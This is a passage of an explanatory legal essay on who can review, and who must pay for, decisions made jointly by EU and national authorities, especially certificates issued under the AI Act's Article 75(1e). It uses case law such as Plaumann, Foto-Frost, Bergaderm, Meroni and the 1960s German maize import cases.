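# Who is liable when EU and national authorities jointly certify an AI system

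## How EU and national authorities decide together, and where each can be sued

The European Union writes a large body of law but has a fairly small staff to apply it, so national authorities do most of that work. EU institutions apply the rules themselves in a few fields, such as competition law, and in a growing number of fields the two levels make decisions together. The courts remain separate, however. The General Court and, above it, the Court of Justice, both in Luxembourg, hear cases against EU bodies, while national courts hear cases against national authorities. When a shared decision harms someone, it can be hard to tell which court they should go to.

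Suppose a company builds an AI system that hospitals use to rank emergency patients by urgency. A national authority tests it and writes a favourable report. The European Commission reads the report and issues a certificate valid in every member state. The testing was careless: the authority never tried the system on small children. In its first winter the system ranks several children with sepsis too low, and they suffer lasting harm. (Article 75 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now provides for certificates with a comparable division of labour.)

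The parents may want the certificate struck down so that no hospital relies on it again. They will need money for the children's care, and they may also want someone in office to explain what happened. EU law treats who may review a decision, who must pay compensation for it and who answers for it politically as separate questions, and parents who succeed on one may fail on another.

### Decisions with more than one author

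This kind of shared work is usually called a composite procedure. Hofmann (2009), in *Composite Decision Making Procedures in EU Administrative Law*, defined it as a multi-step procedure with input from administrative bodies in different jurisdictions, whichever of them issues the final decision. The hard questions about EU liability arise when both an EU body and a national authority take part before the result binds anyone. Hofmann observed that the participants mostly exchange information, such as dossiers, inspection findings and test reports. This matters because courts are used to reviewing decisions, and such information does not look like a decision.

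Hofmann sorts the procedures by who works with whom. Vertical procedures join an EU body with national authorities, as when a farm business applies to its own ministry for EU money and the Commission makes the award. Horizontal procedures run between member states, as when one country's tax office asks another's for a taxpayer's records. Triangular procedures involve an EU body and several states at once. *Access to Justice in Composite Procedures for the Implementation of EU Law* (Eliantonio, 2023) describes the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer goods as triangular. One state might report a toy that children can choke on. The Commission validates the report and passes it on, and authorities elsewhere can then ban the toy.

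Eliantonio, a law professor at Maastricht, further divides the vertical kind by direction. In a bottom-up procedure, the national step comes first. Producers who want EU protection for the name of a cheese apply to their national authority, which checks the application before the Commission takes the final decision. In a top-down procedure, the EU step comes first. Inspectors from the EU's fisheries agency may inspect a fishing boat, but only a member state can impose a penalty. Sometimes both levels act at once. Teams from the European Central Bank and national central banks inspect large banks together, and afterwards it may be impossible to say who contributed what.

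Some procedures also go back and forth between EU and national authorities. Eliantonio's earlier article, *Judicial Review in an Integrated Administration*, gives the example of protected habitats. Each state proposes a list of sites, the Commission selects from it, and the state then designates the selected sites under its own law. Such procedures are hard to classify by direction, so Eliantonio came to prefer asking which authority issues the final act, a simpler criterion. The final act settles an authority's position and produces legal effects. Every earlier act, EU or national, is preparatory. Whether an EU or a national authority issued the final act determines which legal system's courts will hear a challenge to it.

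The authority that makes the decision can change during the procedure. A national authority normally receives and decides an application to sell a genetically modified crop. If another member state objects and does not withdraw its objection, the Commission decides instead, and any challenge to the decision goes to the EU courts in Luxembourg rather than a national court.

The criterion is workable, though it gives a lot of weight to which authority signs last. *Tracing an Unfinished Arc* (Csatlós, 2026), a recent survey of the field, describes the resulting mismatch, in which several jurisdictions divide the decision-making but the legal effects often appear in a single act of one authority. In the hospital example, all the carelessness occurred at the national level, but the Commission adopted the final act.

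### Who may review the decision

The main way to challenge an EU act is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which must be brought within two months. If it succeeds, the EU courts declare the act void for everyone. The act must be final. Since a 1981 judgment involving IBM, the Court of Justice has refused to hear challenges to provisional steps that only prepare a decision. This rule makes sense within a single administration, because anyone who challenges the final act can contest the earlier steps in the same action. It works less well when the earlier steps belong to a different legal order, over which the court has no power.

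Member states and the main EU institutions can bring the action without showing any personal stake. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), private applicants can challenge only an act addressed to them, an act "of direct and individual concern to them", or a regulatory act that concerns them directly and needs no further implementation. Direct concern means that the act itself changes the applicant's legal position and leaves no real discretion to those who carry it out.

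Individual concern is the harder condition to meet. The test comes from *Plaumann* (1963), in which an importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its duty on clementines from outside the Community. The Court held that an applicant must have attributes or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else and single it out just as if the decision had been addressed to it. The importer could not bring the challenge because anyone could start importing clementines.

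The company that makes the hospital system is well placed to meet that test, because the certificate is addressed to it, as a refusal would have been. The parents are in the same position as the clementine importer, or a worse one, since any patient in any hospital might have been harmed. A certificate for one company's product also does not look like a regulatory act, which must apply generally. So a manufacturer can challenge a refusal in the EU courts in Luxembourg, but the people at risk from an approval generally cannot challenge it there. Critics have attacked the *Plaumann* test on this ground for decades. The Court has replied that loosening the test would require a Treaty amendment and bring a flood of cases, and that anyone it excludes can go to a national court.

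The national route depends on the preliminary reference, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice under Article 267 TFEU what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. Until *Foto-Frost*, a case that arose from a composite procedure, it was unsettled whether a national court could decide the validity of an EU act itself.

Heinz Frost, a German dealer in photographic goods, bought East German binoculars from traders in Denmark and the United Kingdom in 1980 and 1981. German customs let them in free of duty, then concluded on a later check that duty was payable. The customs office thought Frost deserved a waiver because the mistake had been its own, but only the Commission could decide on sums above 2,000 ECU (the European unit of account before the euro). The German finance ministry sent the request to the Commission, which refused it, and the customs office billed Frost DM 64,346.53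 in duty, plus import tax. Frost challenged the bill, but not the Commission's refusal, in the Hamburg finance court. The court suspected that the refusal was unlawful and asked whether it could rule on that itself.

The Court of Justice (1987) held that a national court may examine an EU act and uphold it, but only the Court of Justice may declare it invalid. Otherwise the same act might be valid in one member state and invalid in another. The Court added that it already had the exclusive power to annul EU acts, so letting other courts invalidate them would make the system incoherent. It also considered itself better placed to judge, because the institution that made the act can appear before it to defend it. The Court left open a possible exception for urgent interim measures. It then declared the Commission's refusal invalid because Frost had met every condition for a waiver. The Commission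 conceded during the case that he had filled in his customs declaration correctly.

Frost got a complete remedy without suing an EU body, but he had a national act, the bill, to challenge in a national court. The harmed parents may have no such act if the Commission's certificate takes effect without a national decision. Their best chance would then be to sue the manufacturer or the testing authority in their own country and argue in that case that the certificate is invalid. Since the *TWD* judgment of 1994, anyone who clearly could have brought an annulment action but missed the two-month deadline can no longer challenge the same act through a national court. That rule would bar the manufacturer but not the parents, who could not have sued in time.

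A national court can refer a question about an EU step in a procedure to the Court of Justice, but the Court of Justice cannot ask a national court whether a national step was lawful. Hofmann proposed in 2009 that it should be able to, and that courts in different member states should be able to ask each other such questions. Nobody has adopted the idea, although the 2018 *Berlusconi* judgment dealt with part of the problem by allowing the EU courts to examine some national preparatory acts themselves.

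Eliantonio identifies another gap, which concerns bodies in these procedures that are neither EU nor national. One example is the group of member state representatives that tries to settle disagreements over medicine licences. Article 263 does not cover this group because it is not an EU body or agency, and no national court would regard it as a national authority.

### Who must pay

A person harmed by an EU body can bring an action for damages in the EU courts under Articles 268 and 340 TFEU, without having to show individual concern. The harm can come from an inspection, a press release or a leaked file as well as from a final act. The parents, who could not get the certificate annulled, can still ask the General Court to order the Commission to pay damages, and to decide the claim the judges would have to consider whether issuing the certificate was lawful. Hofmann noted that an action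 for damages is often the only way to get a ruling on the legality of conduct short of a formal decision.

The judges largely developed the conditions for liability themselves. Paul Craig points out that the Court had little to start from, because the Treaty required it to derive the Community's liability from general principles common to the member states' laws and did not address the liability of the states themselves.

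In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice established that a member state must compensate people for harm it causes by breaching EU law. Italy had not set up the guarantee funds that a directive required for employees of insolvent companies, and workers with unpaid wages sued the state. Foubert (1996) observed in *Case Law* that, after the ruling, such liability no longer depended on whether a country had its own system of public tort liability, though many points remained open.

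In *Brasserie du pêcheur*, the Court of Justice (1996) set out when a claimant can recover from a state that breaks EU law. The case joined the claim of a French brewery, which German beer purity rules had shut out of Germany, with that of Spanish-owned fishing companies, which a British statute had shut out of British waters. A claimant can recover if the rule the state broke was meant to confer rights on individuals, the breach was sufficiently serious, and the breach directly caused the damage. The claimant sues in the national courts. According to the judgment, as published on BAILII, the state pays under its own liability law, provided that its conditions are no less favourable than for similar domestic claims and do not make recovery impossible in practice.

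Four years later, in *Laboratoires pharmaceutiques Bergaderm and Goupil v Commission* (2000), the Court of Justice applied the same conditions to the EU itself. Bergaderm made Bergasol, a sun oil containing bergamot essence, which naturally includes a molecule that scientists suspected of causing cancer. Germany asked for a limit in 1987. A scientific committee recommended one in 1990 and confirmed its opinion three times, and a committee of member state representatives voted in favour, with only France dissenting. In July 1995 the Commission capped such molecules in sun products at 1 milligram per kilogram. Bergaderm went into liquidation that year. The company and its chief executive together claimed about 314 million French francs.

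They lost, but the judgment set the test for EU liability. The Court reasoned that the protection of individuals cannot depend on whether a national or an EU authority caused the harm. A claimant against the EU, like a claimant against a member state, must therefore show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to confer rights on individuals, damage, and a direct causal link between the two. Whether a breach is serious enough depends mainly on how much discretion the authority had. If it had discretion, the claimant must prove that it "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". If it had little or none, simply breaking the rule may be enough. The same test applies to general measures and to decisions about one company.

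This is a demanding test, and in a certification case it depends on how the legislation is worded. If the law says that a medical AI system must be tested on every age group it will serve, an authority that leaves out children has broken a rule that gave it no choice, and the parents need to show little more on this point. If the law requires only "appropriate" testing, they must prove that no authority acting within its powers could have tested so badly. They must also show that the testing rule was meant to give patients rights, and the authority will reply that it was meant to serve the public in general. *Bergaderm* also gives the Commission some support, because the lower court had found nothing wrong with its following a scientific opinion based on many meetings and specialist reports. It is unclear how far that protects an institution that follows a careless opinion.

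Causation is especially hard to establish when two authorities have acted, because each can blame the other. In one example, Hans-Martin Tillack, a journalist at the German magazine *Stern*, had written about alleged fraud inside the Commission. According to Hofmann, the Commission's anti-fraud office, OLAF, publicly accused Tillack of bribing a source and sent the accusation to Belgian and German prosecutors, although the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, had found that it lacked a reliable factual basis. In March 2004 the Belgian authorities searched his home and offices and took his documents and computers.

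The Belgian courts would not help the journalist Hans-Martin Tillack because they believed they could not check information from an EU body. The EU courts would not annul OLAF's referral because it was a preparatory act and Belgium had been free not to act on it. For the same reason, they saw no causal link between the referral and the harm he feared from OLAF's use of the seized papers, though OLAF would never have had access to those papers without the referral. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found that Belgium had violated his freedom of expression, but it had no jurisdiction over OLAF.

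EU judges have reasoned similarly about the EU's shared alert systems. In *Malagutti* and *Bowland*, companies sought damages over allegedly wrong information that had led to national measures. The judges rejected both claims, treating the Commission as having merely passed on a warning for which the issuing state was fully responsible. Eliantonio concludes from these cases that the judges see the EU's part in such procedures as close to a formality.

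The hospital case is less one-sided because the Commission signs the certificate instead of only relaying a message. Even so, the Commission would say that the fault lay in the national testing, and the national authority would say that it had only advised. The parents cannot sue both in one court, because the General Court cannot order a national authority to pay and a national court cannot order the Commission to. Only a few fields, such as police data-sharing through Europol, have special legislation that makes an EU body and a state jointly and severally liable, so that each owes the victim the whole sum. Elsewhere the parents may have to bring separate cases in two legal systems, with the risk that each court puts more of the blame on the defendant in the other case.

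Under Article 46 of the Court's Statute, claims against the EU expire five years after the event that gave rise to them, and the EU courts count from when the damage materialised. A letter asking the institution for compensation interrupts this period only if the claimant sues promptly afterwards. Claims against a member state have national time limits, which can be shorter, so parents who spend several years pursuing the Commission may run out of time to sue the testing authority.

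### Who answers politically

Political responsibility does not depend on illegality. A minister may have to resign over testing that was lawful but poor, without any court ruling. But political responsibility is also split between the EU and national levels. Hofmann complained in 2009 that each parliament controls only its own administration. The European Parliament can question the Commission about the hospital certificate and, in an extreme case, force the whole Commission out with a vote of censure, but the national officials who skipped the tests do not answer to it. They answer to a minister, who answers to a national parliament, and that parliament cannot hold the Commission to account for having relied on them.

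Ombudsmen have the same limits. The European Ombudsman may investigate only EU bodies, and can recommend but not order. In Tillack's case, OLAF referred him to the prosecutors after the Ombudsman had found against OLAF, and in 2005 the Ombudsman could do no more than report the matter to the European Parliament. By 2006, almost 90 ombudsman offices across Europe had formed a network to pass complaints to the competent one. The network helps less when a complaint is about what happened between two authorities. Hofmann wanted an independent agency that could step into a joint procedure while it was still running, with powers over both the EU and the national participants, but no such agency exists.

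## The AI Act's joint certificate: the AI Office and notified bodies

The hospital certificate was an invented example, but the EU now has a similar real procedure. It comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the 2024 AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Much of the regulation postpones deadlines or reduces paperwork. It also adds Article 75(1e) to the Act, which makes the Commission responsible for testing certain AI systems before they go on sale and requires it to have outside testing organisations do the work on its behalf.

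### Who checks what

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for, and Annex III lists eight such areas, including biometrics (recognising or classifying people from their bodies), critical infrastructure, hiring, policing and the courts. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

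For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider alone checks whether the system complies. It then signs a declaration of compliance and thereby assumes responsibility for it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws a distinction that applies here: more documentation from a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification.

Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers need a notified body unless they have fully applied official technical standards. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It must be independent of the providers it assesses. The Commission and other member states can object to a designation within two weeks or two months, depending on the evidence behind it. If any of them objects, the Commission decides.

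AI systems in Annex I products go through the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body too. Jacobs and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on older product law because it classifies risk with too little regard for dangers specific to AI.

Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities supervise it. They can demand documents, inspect premises and order a system off the market. For some systems, the AI Office does this instead. The AI Office is part of the Commission. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, so a legal complaint about the AI Office is a complaint about the Commission.

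General-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, need no certificate or other approval before release (the worked example near the end covers proposals to require approval). Their providers must document them, and providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and require changes. Article 75(1e) concerns AI systems built on these models, not the models themselves.

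| | Check before sale | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system built on the provider's own general-purpose model | Notified body acting for the Commission, or the provider itself if it has applied the standards | AI Office |
| Biometric system built on another company's model | Notified body, or the provider itself if it has applied the standards | National authority |
| Other uses in Annex III | The provider itself | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office |
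| AI in an Annex I product, such as a medical device | The procedure for that product, often with a notified body | Usually a national authority |
| General-purpose model | None | AI Office |

### How the procedure works

A provider whose system needs the joint procedure applies to the Commission. Article 75(1e), reproduced as enacted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office "responsible for conformity assessments and tests" of the system. These must verify that the system meets the Act's requirements and may go on the market. The Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, which "shall act on behalf of the Commission". The Commission may withdraw the delegation immediately if a body does the work inadequately. The provider pays the body directly.

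Article 43 lets a provider choose any notified body, but in this procedure the provider applies to the Commission and the Commission entrusts the work, so it is unclear who chooses the body. It is also unclear who signs the certificate. Article 44 refers to certificates that notified bodies issue, which suggests that the body signs. But Article 75(1e) has the Commission hand over only the "performance" of tests and assessments, which suggests that it could keep the final decision. The signature may determine which authority issued the final act and therefore which courts can review it.

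The European Commission had originally asked for a larger role. Under its November 2025 proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it would "organise and carry out" the assessments itself and could use notified bodies if it wished. Like a notified body, it would have to follow the prescribed procedures and test with the rigour the Act requires. The proposal contained no power to withdraw a delegation. The Commission estimated that all its new supervisory work under the proposal, together with a controlled environment for companies to try out AI systems, would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other posts.

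Spain was among several governments that were uneasy. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of national comments from March, it warned that the Commission could lose its independence as a supervisor if it also assessed the systems it supervised. Spain wanted the Commission to prove that it met the requirements for notified bodies and to go through the same notification procedure, with experts from the member states taking part. It called this highly desirable, though not a red line. It also asked how the Commission would choose among notified bodies without favouring some of them.

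In a note of 17 April, the Presidency, which negotiates for the governments, asked them to be flexible on five topics, including the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities (Council of the EU, 2026). The final law moves partly towards Spain's position. The Commission can no longer choose to test systems itself, so the tester and the supervisor are different organisations, but the supervisor remains responsible for the test. The law does not require the Commission to qualify as a notified body, and it drops the sentence that would have applied a notified body's duties to the Commission.

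Because the enacted text requires the Commission to outsource the work, the Commission has nobody to entrust it to if no suitable notified body exists when a provider applies. The November draft would have let the Commission do the work itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that as of early 2026 no member state had formally designated a notified body under the AI Act.

### Which systems need the certificate

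The procedure applies only when the AI Office supervises the system and Article 43 requires a third-party assessment. Very few systems are likely to meet both conditions.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same "undertaking", developed both. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 75(1) excludes several kinds of system built on a provider's own model from the AI Office's competence: systems in Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves.

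Many of the remaining systems fail the second condition. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on the company's own general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the tool, but the company assesses it alone, because hiring is one of the seven areas where Article 43 provides for self-assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can currently require a notified body. The biometrics category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. It excludes unlocking a phone with one's face, which only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

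Even a provider of a biometric system can assess the system alone if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical standards that European standards organisations draft at the Commission's request, or substitute specifications that the Commission has adopted. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has not fully applied them. If a standard comes with restrictions, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

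A clear case would be a company that trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build a system that recognises banned football supporters at stadium gates, in a country where clubs may legally use one. If the company has not followed the standards in full, it must apply to the Commission. The hospital system that ranks emergency patients would not go through this procedure. It would probably be a medical device, and the AI Office has no competence over Annex I products built on a provider's own model. If it were not a medical device, its provider could assess it alone.

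The exception for Annex I products appears only in the part of Article 75(1) about companies that build on their own models, not in the part about very large platforms. Based on the wording alone, a medical AI tool inside such a platform might therefore also need the joint procedure.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, Article 43 has a market surveillance authority act as the notified body. Austria argued in its comments that, for systems under the AI Office's supervision, that authority would be the AI Office. The final text does not address this point. If Austria is right, the Commission would do the testing itself, which is hard to reconcile with its duty to entrust tests to notified bodies.

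Some governments disliked the proposed division of supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. Germany objected that the supervisor would depend on who had developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cases with a cross-border element. The Czech Republic and Italy asked for a clearer meaning of "undertaking", because a group of companies could otherwise dispute whether the AI Office or a national authority was in charge. The final text uses the word without defining it.

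Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. If it did this for hiring, the job-applicant tool would need the joint procedure.

The requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. (For Annex I products the date is 2 August 2028.) The EU had planned to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older stadium system could therefore remain in use for years without a certificate, and courts are unlikely to consider Article 75(1e) soon.

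### Who has to act when something goes wrong

Under the AI Act, the provider remains responsible for compliance whoever did the testing. The notified body must have liability insurance under Article 31(9), unless its member state assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment directly. The body must also take full responsibility for any subcontractor it uses. Neither rule on notified bodies mentions the EU as possibly liable, even though a notified body may now work for the Commission.

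Certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years under Article 44, and a new assessment can extend them. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Article 44 also requires a procedure for appealing notified bodies' decisions, but doesn't specify who may appeal or who hears the case. In ordinary certification, an appeal within the body may be an adequate first step. If the body decides on behalf of the Commission, however, a private company's appeal panel would be reviewing what may be a Commission decision.

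The national authority that designated the body keeps its powers over it. If the body fails in its duties, that authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and make the body withdraw certificates it should not have issued. So a national authority may be able to force the body to withdraw a certificate it issued on behalf of the Commission.

The Commission has its own power over the notified body. Article 37 requires it to investigate, "where necessary", any case in which there is reason to doubt a body's competence. If the Commission finds a problem, it informs the member state, and if the member state does not act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. In the joint procedure, it can also end the delegation at once. This is faster but affects only the Commission's own assignments, so the body could continue certifying systems for other providers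 until its designation was suspended or withdrawn.

National authorities have a smaller role once a system falls under the AI Office. When an AI system causes a serious incident, the provider reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to inform the country where the harm happened, although Portugal had asked how the procedure would work in such cases. Under Article 75(1d), the AI Office must notify the national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system on that authority's market. The authority can respond but cannot veto the decision. This duty covers only restrictive decisions, so it does not require notice before a favourable certificate is issued.

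The Netherlands had pointed out that, under the draft, national authorities could not step in if the AI Office chose not to act, even if they suspected a breach. Article 75(2a) partly addresses this. A national authority with good grounds for suspicion can ask the AI Office to look into a system, giving the facts and the provisions in question. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The national authority still cannot act in its place. If the AI Office refuses, the member state could try to challenge the refusal in the EU courts, but would first have to persuade them that the reply is a final act.

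These provisions could help an injured person prove that someone knew about a problem. Suppose the notified body never tested the stadium system on dark-skinned faces, and guards injure a man whom the system wrongly matched with a banned supporter. If a national authority had sent the AI Office a reasoned request about the same fault a year earlier, the Commission would find it hard to claim ignorance.

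### Whose mistake it is

None of these provisions allocates liability for damages. Articles 75 to 75d deal with supervision, inspections, commitments and fines, and the articles on notified bodies and certificates address liability only through the insurance requirement. They contain no equivalent of the joint liability clause in the Europol legislation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but later withdrew it.

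The omission stands out because the legislators were careful about judicial review elsewhere in the same amendment. The AI Office must tell companies that they can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review its binding information requests and inspection decisions. A national judge who authorises an inspection may check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU court may rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful. The EU court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. There is no such rule for certificates, so the answer depends on what it means for a notified body to act "on behalf of the Commission".

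One possibility is that the notified body's error counts as the EU's. The AI Office is "responsible" for the assessments, the provider applies to the Commission, and the law describes the arrangement as a delegation the Commission can end. It is a familiar idea in law that people must answer for how others do a job they have given them to do in their name. On this view, the certificate is a Commission act. The provider can challenge a refusal before the General Court, a national court cannot declare the certificate invalid under *Foto-Frost*, and the injured man can claim damages from the EU in Luxembourg. Article 340 TFEU would still be an obstacle to his claim, because it makes the EU liable for damage caused by its institutions or its servants in the performance of their duties. A private testing company's employees are not EU servants in any ordinary sense, so the General Court would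 have to accept that their work counts as the Commission's.

On another view, the error is attributable to the notified body alone. The body is a legal person under national law, it carries its own insurance, Article 44 treats it as the issuer of certificates, and the provider pays it directly. Article 75a(5) offers some support by comparison. It allows a national authority to investigate "on behalf and for the account of the AI Office", but the authority's officials exercise their powers under national law, so acting for the Commission does not automatically take someone out of national law. The injured man would sue the body in a national court, perhaps under ordinary negligence rules, which could be easier for him than proving a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. National law would decide whether a certifier owes anything to people it has no contract with, and the litigation over PIP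 breast implants shows how uncertain that is. This view also gives the Commission's "responsibility" little meaning.

The body and the Commission may also both be liable, each for its own failure. The body would answer in the national courts for careless testing. The Commission would answer in Luxembourg for choosing a body it had reason to doubt, ignoring incident reports or leaving the delegation in place too long. The General Court would not have to treat private testers as EU servants. But the claimant would have to prove a separate breach by the Commission, and most of the relevant rules give the Commission discretion. It "may" withdraw the delegation, and it must investigate a body "where necessary". Under *Bergaderm*, that discretion makes a sufficiently serious breach harder to prove. The claimant would also have to bring two cases.

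For compensation, holding both the Commission and the notified body liable fits the text best, since it gives some effect to both the insurance rule and the Commission's responsibility. The argument for treating the certificate as the Commission's own is stronger for judicial review. The Act makes the Commission responsible for deciding whether these systems may enter the market, and it would be odd if the EU courts could not review that decision merely because the Commission had someone else do the testing. These answers are compatible, since the certificate could be reviewed as an EU act while the notified body could still be liable for negligence under national law.

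The injured man would fare worst if the General Court rejected his claim because the fault was the notified body's, and a national court rejected it because the body was only acting for the Commission. A national court could reduce that risk by asking the Court of Justice early, in a preliminary reference, what "on behalf of the Commission" means.

### Limits on delegating the decision

Another question is whether the EU may delegate this much to a private body at all. The leading case is *Meroni*, from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two bodies under Belgian private law to run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal, including working out how much steel companies had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a decision ordering it to pay, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The High Authority had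 adopted the bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them.

The Court held that an institution cannot delegate more power than it has, and that the delegate must be subject to the same conditions as the institution, such as the duty to give reasons and review by the courts. The institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would transfer responsibility to someone the Treaty did not give it to. In 2014 the Court was more relaxed about the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling, since the legislation set detailed limits on it. Unlike a private testing company, however, that authority is an EU agency whose actions the EU courts can review.

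Notified bodies have certified products for decades with few objections under *Meroni*, because they were not exercising a power that belonged to an EU institution. Article 75(1e) changes this by making the Commission responsible for the assessment and then delegating the work. Scholars have written little about this provision, but a *Meroni* objection is easy to foresee.

The Commission can reasonably reply that testing one product against legal requirements is a technical task, not a matter of economic policy, and that it can check the work and withdraw the delegation. This is convincing where there are detailed standards to test against. But under Article 43, a provider must use a notified body when standards do not exist or when it has not followed them fully, and these are the cases where the body has the most discretion. Without a standard, the body has to decide for itself what level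 of accuracy is "appropriate" for a system that recognises faces at a stadium.

The Court could avoid striking down the paragraph by holding that the Commission must take the final decision itself. The notified body would test the system and report, and the Commission would examine the report and sign or refuse the certificate. The wording allows this, since the Commission entrusts only the performance of tests and assessments. The report would then be a preparatory act, and the provider could challenge the Commission's decision in Luxembourg. The Commission could not sign whatever it received, the way the High Authority had done with the scrap figures, so it would need staff who could judge the tests.

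*Meroni* is more useful to a company seeking to annul a refusal than to someone who has been harmed. In *Vreugdenhil* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the rules dividing powers between the EU institutions exist to keep the balance between them, not to protect individuals, so breaching them cannot by itself make the EU liable for damages. The same reasoning would probably apply to an unlawful delegation. The man injured at the stadium could argue, perhaps correctly, that the notified body should never have had the power to approve the system, but to get compensation he would still have to show that the testing or supervision broke a rule meant to protect him.

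## Grain import licences: when the Commission wrongly approves a national measure

When an injured person has to sue both a notified body and the Commission, the courts need a rule about which case goes first. The Court of Justice set one in 1967, in a dispute over French maize. Germany had stopped issuing import licences, the Commission had wrongly approved this, and importers were claiming the same losses from Germany and the Commission.

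### The zero levy

Under Regulation No 19, a 1962 regulation on the grain market, a member state charged a levy on grain from other member states so that cheap imports would not disturb its own market. The levy was the importing state's threshold price minus the frontier price, which the Commission fixed for grain from the exporting country. If the frontier price was at or above the threshold price, the levy was zero.

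On 27 September 1963 the Commission fixed the frontier price for French maize. It did not know what the new harvest would cost, so it used prices for the old one, which were above the German threshold price. As a result, the German import agency in Frankfurt posted a levy of 0.00 DM in its offices on 1 October. Maize from the new harvest actually cost less than the threshold price. From that day, importers could also fix the levy in advance, at the rate in force when they applied, for maize they would import three months later. A dealer who applied on 1 October could therefore expect to import cheap maize in January 1964, pay no levy and sell it at German prices.

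Dealers applied for very large quantities. The German government feared that large amounts of cheap maize would arrive in January and suspended the licences the same day. It relied on Article 22 of the regulation, which allowed protective measures when imports threatened serious disturbance of the market. That afternoon the agency took down its notice, and the Commission corrected its price with effect from 2 October. On 3 October the agency rejected the applications, and the Commission authorised Germany to keep the suspension in place until the end of 4 October.

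### Whose measure it was

Two of the importers, Alfred Toepfer of Hamburg and Getreide-Import of Duisburg, asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation. The Commission objected that its decision did not concern them directly or individually, because it was addressed to Germany and any harm came from the German suspension.

The Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, largely agreed. Roemer (1964), in *Opinion of Mr Roemer*, argued that responsibility stayed with the German government because it had acted on its own initiative and could drop the measure whenever it liked. It had ordered the agency to issue licences again from 4 October, when the authorisation still had a day to run. But the importers suspected that German and Commission officials had agreed to use Article 22 to undo the pricing mistake, and proof of that might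 have changed his answer. He advised the judges to hear the whole case before ruling on whether the importers could bring it.

The Court of Justice disagreed with him in *Toepfer* (1965). It noted that the Commission had to decide within four working days whether a protective measure should stay, change or end, and that its decision took effect at once. A decision to end the suspension would plainly have concerned the importers directly. The Court considered it illogical to treat a decision to keep the suspension differently, because that decision made the German measure valid rather than merely approving it.

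The importers also met the test of individual concern that the clementine importer in *Plaumann* had failed. Because the Commission had fixed a new price from 2 October, the suspension affected only importers who had applied on 1 October. By the time the Commission decided, nobody could join that group, and the Commission could know who belonged to it. The Court annulled the authorisation on 1 July 1965.

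The result differs from the Tillack case and the product alerts, where EU judges saw the EU's role as passing on information. Here the national measure could stay in force only with the Commission's approval, and that was enough to let the people it harmed sue in the EU courts.

### What the importers could claim

The annulment did not bring the importers any money. They sued the Community for damages in Luxembourg while also suing Germany, in the finance courts for refunds of the levy and in the ordinary courts for damages. The Court of Justice joined fourteen of the Luxembourg claims in *Firma E Kampffmeyer and others v Commission of the EEC* (1967). According to the German lawyer Josef Jurina's commentary, *Die Auslegung von Art. 215 Abs. 2 EWGV durch den Gerichtshof* (1968), this was the Court's first judgment on the basic principles of the Community's non-contractual liability.

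The Court found the Commission at fault. Article 22 was for serious disturbances that could endanger the aims of the common agricultural policy, but the Commission had used it to deal with problems caused by its own wrong price. The Commission knew at the time that importers had already applied for licences, relying on a rate the agency had announced in accordance with the rules.

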